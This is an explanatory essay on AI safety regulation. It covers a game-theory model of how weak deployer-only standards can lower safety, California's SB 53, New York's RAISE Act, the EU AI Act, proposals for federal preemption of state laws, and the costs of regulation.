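Sexual deepfakes are the hardest case for outside defenses. A student who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate can send it to friends in a private chat, where a filter may never check it. The Take It Down Act requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but by then classmates may have seen them. An image generator can refuse the request before any harm is done, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that training models to refuse can deter casual offenders. A common minimum safeguard suits this case because few honest customers need to make such images. The agreement that postponed Europe's rules for high-risk AI also included a ban on AI systems for making them.

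### How a weak rule can lower safety

A minimum safeguard has to specify which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for deployers alone can make the product less safe than no rule, even though the deployer may seem the natural choice because it knows whether its chatbot advises patients or sells shoes.

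In their model, a developer works on safety first, a deployer adds to it, and the two share the revenue. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product earns each firm $1, and that a firm doing x units of the work pays

cost = x² / 100

so that every extra unit costs more than the last. Without a rule, each firm does 50 units, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than $1. The product ends up with 100 units. The first row of the table shows this result, and the others show two possible rules.

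| Rule | Developer's work | Deployer's work | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | $75 | $75 |
| Deployer must bring the product to 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | $80 | $16 |
| Developer must reach 60, and deployer must bring the product to 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 | $84 | $84 |

In this example, the product reaches 100 without a standard, and any standard above 75 and below 100 lowers safety. If the standard is 80, the developer knows that the deployer has to make up any shortfall, so it can stop its own safety work and earn $80 instead of $75. The deployer does the minimum and still makes a small profit.

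Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever costs rise this way and each firm would otherwise invest in both safety and performance. In their simulations, letting the firms renegotiate their shares of the revenue didn't prevent it. A standard that binds only the developer never backfires in their model.

The last row shows how a rule for both firms can leave both better off. Each firm receives only half of what its safety work earns, so each does too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the developer knows that the deployer would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had finished. A rule that binds both firms makes the deployer's promise believable.

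Tsoy's model of competing deployers doesn't produce the backfire, because deployers there make up for whatever the developer leaves out until they reach their own target. A standard below that target doesn't change what they do, so the developer gains nothing from it. But in the example above, the deployer adds 50 units to whatever it receives. If the developer did nothing and there were no rule, the product would have only 50 units, and the developer would lose revenue. The standard of 80 forces the deployer to bring the product up to 80, so the developer loses much less revenue by doing nothing.

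Which model is closer to reality depends on the deployer. A bank with its own engineers may well work toward a target. A small firm that does no safety work fits neither model well, and a standard it can't meet may lead it to stop using AI. Laufer and colleagues mainly analyze a single deployer and leave competition between deployers open. But neither model gives a reason to regulate deployers alone, and in both, a standard for the developer never reduces total safety.

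### Rules before release

If a company could never pay for the damage it might cause, a rule has to work before the damage happens. California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and they must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about such dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

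Neither law sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied, though the plan may embarrass it in front of customers and staff. The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them.

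The maximum fines also differ. California's is $1 million per violation, while the EU's is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, a developer left out $1 billion of filters because it expected the disaster they would prevent to cost it only $0.8 billion a year. Suppose it had promised those filters in its safety plan. A single $1 million fine for breaking the promise wouldn't change its decision. If its worldwide revenue were $30 billion a year, a European fine could reach $900 million, and the developer would install the filters if it were sure it would have to pay that much.

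A rule that applies only at release can come too late, because models can do damage while developers are still testing them. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The lawsuit alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The case will test how much a state can do about dangerous development after it has happened.

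Customers can't pressure a developer over a model that isn't on sale. CNAS therefore recommends requiring developers to tell the government about severe risks from models they use internally. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and a break-in that happens during a test and injures nobody may not count.

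### Rules that apply to every competitor

Narayanan and Kapoor list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and airlines among earlier industries that raced to the bottom on safety. In their view, such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety, so they favor separate rules for each sector that uses AI. Aviation regulators, for instance, have held AI to the same safety standards as other equipment.

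Sector rules suit a robotaxi or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but they don't cover a model still in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races at that stage because they expect most harm to come from use. The test break-ins of 2026 are evidence against relying on that expectation, since they happened before any sector's regulator had a product to inspect.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23, 2026, would impose common requirements on AI developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments among them. The requirements would vary with the size of the developer. If every large developer had to pass an audit, none could gain time by skipping it, but neither the bill nor the White House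 accord would remove the incentive to hurry.

A slower pace would need either a law or an agreement between competitors. CNAS wants the government to explain when antitrust law allows developers to work together on safety. It also warns that if the United States paused progress until the risks were fully resolved, the country could lose its lead over rivals that didn't pause. A national rule can stop a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has much less influence over a Chinese developer that gives its model away.

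### Will Congress override the states?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't itself repeal them. A White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights. California's rules for companion chatbots may therefore be more likely to survive than SB 53.

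In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, but not state laws on AI use. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft could override all three state laws aimed at leading developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the third, a frontier safety bill from Illinois, had passed shortly before the draft appeared.

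Industry, civil society groups and labor unions opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The narrower FRONTIER Act was drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. In late November, Rubenstein (2026) was still urging the states in *The Myth of Inevitability* to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

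There is a good argument for one national rule. A developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state, and complying with several sets of deadlines and definitions costs money without making anyone safer. But Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place. States could then still regulate the businesses that use AI but not the companies that develop it, an arrangement that Laufer and colleagues found can backfire. The June draft includes federal duties for leading developers, which would avoid this problem if they were strong enough.

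### What regulation can cost

Regulation can protect large companies from competition. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for a start-up earning $50 million. The start-up may leave the market, and customers then have fewer alternatives when a large developer's product fails.

Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies, as California does from its heaviest duties. But small companies can also be judgment-proof, like the small Texas drillers, so a revenue threshold exempts some of the firms with the fewest assets to lose in a lawsuit. A threshold based on computing power covers a small firm with a very large model, but it misses capable models that developers have learned to train with less computing power. Testing a model's capabilities would be more accurate than either threshold,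 but someone has to pay for the tests.

In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argued in September 2026 that the AI safety movement, including industry leaders, is pushing to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". Petti fears that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public without the knowledge and tools to defend itself against harmful uses of AI. This is a strong objection to licensing, under which a few approved companies could decide what everyone else may study. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to publish safety plans or report accidents, because such a duty gives outsiders more information.

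Concentration can also create new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if thousands of products rely on the same model, one weakness exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. CNAS adds that a single dominant AI company could become too big to fail, and so harder for the government to discipline.

Regulation can also slow down useful products. If a good diagnostic tool reaches hospitals a year late, some patients die who would have lived, and their families will probably never know. These losses are as hard to see as a chatbot's unnoticed errors, so a regulator that fears blame may give them too little weight. Badly drawn rules can cause such delays. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a law that treats everything in insurance as high-risk places the same duties on software that merely reads scanned forms as on software that rejects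 claims. They don't see this as a reason to avoid regulation, which can also help a technology spread. In 2000, for instance, an American law gave electronic signatures legal force, which encouraged online commerce.

The hardest problem is that regulators know less about AI than the companies they regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that officials can't reliably identify risks before a product is in use, and that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too poorly supported to justify restricting people's freedom. They recommend measures that would help whether or not the worst fears are right, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and research on how criminals actually use AI. CNAS expects rigid rules to work badly because the technology changes so fast.

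Regulators can demand information that customers can't get, such as incident reports. These would show which failures are common, and regulators could tighten the rules for those and leave the rest alone. Learning gradually works for errors, fraud and harm to children, which happen often, but not for an attack that kills thousands of people, because the first clear evidence might be the attack itself. To prevent such an attack, regulators have to act on tests and near misses, and they will sometimes restrict a model that would have done no harm.
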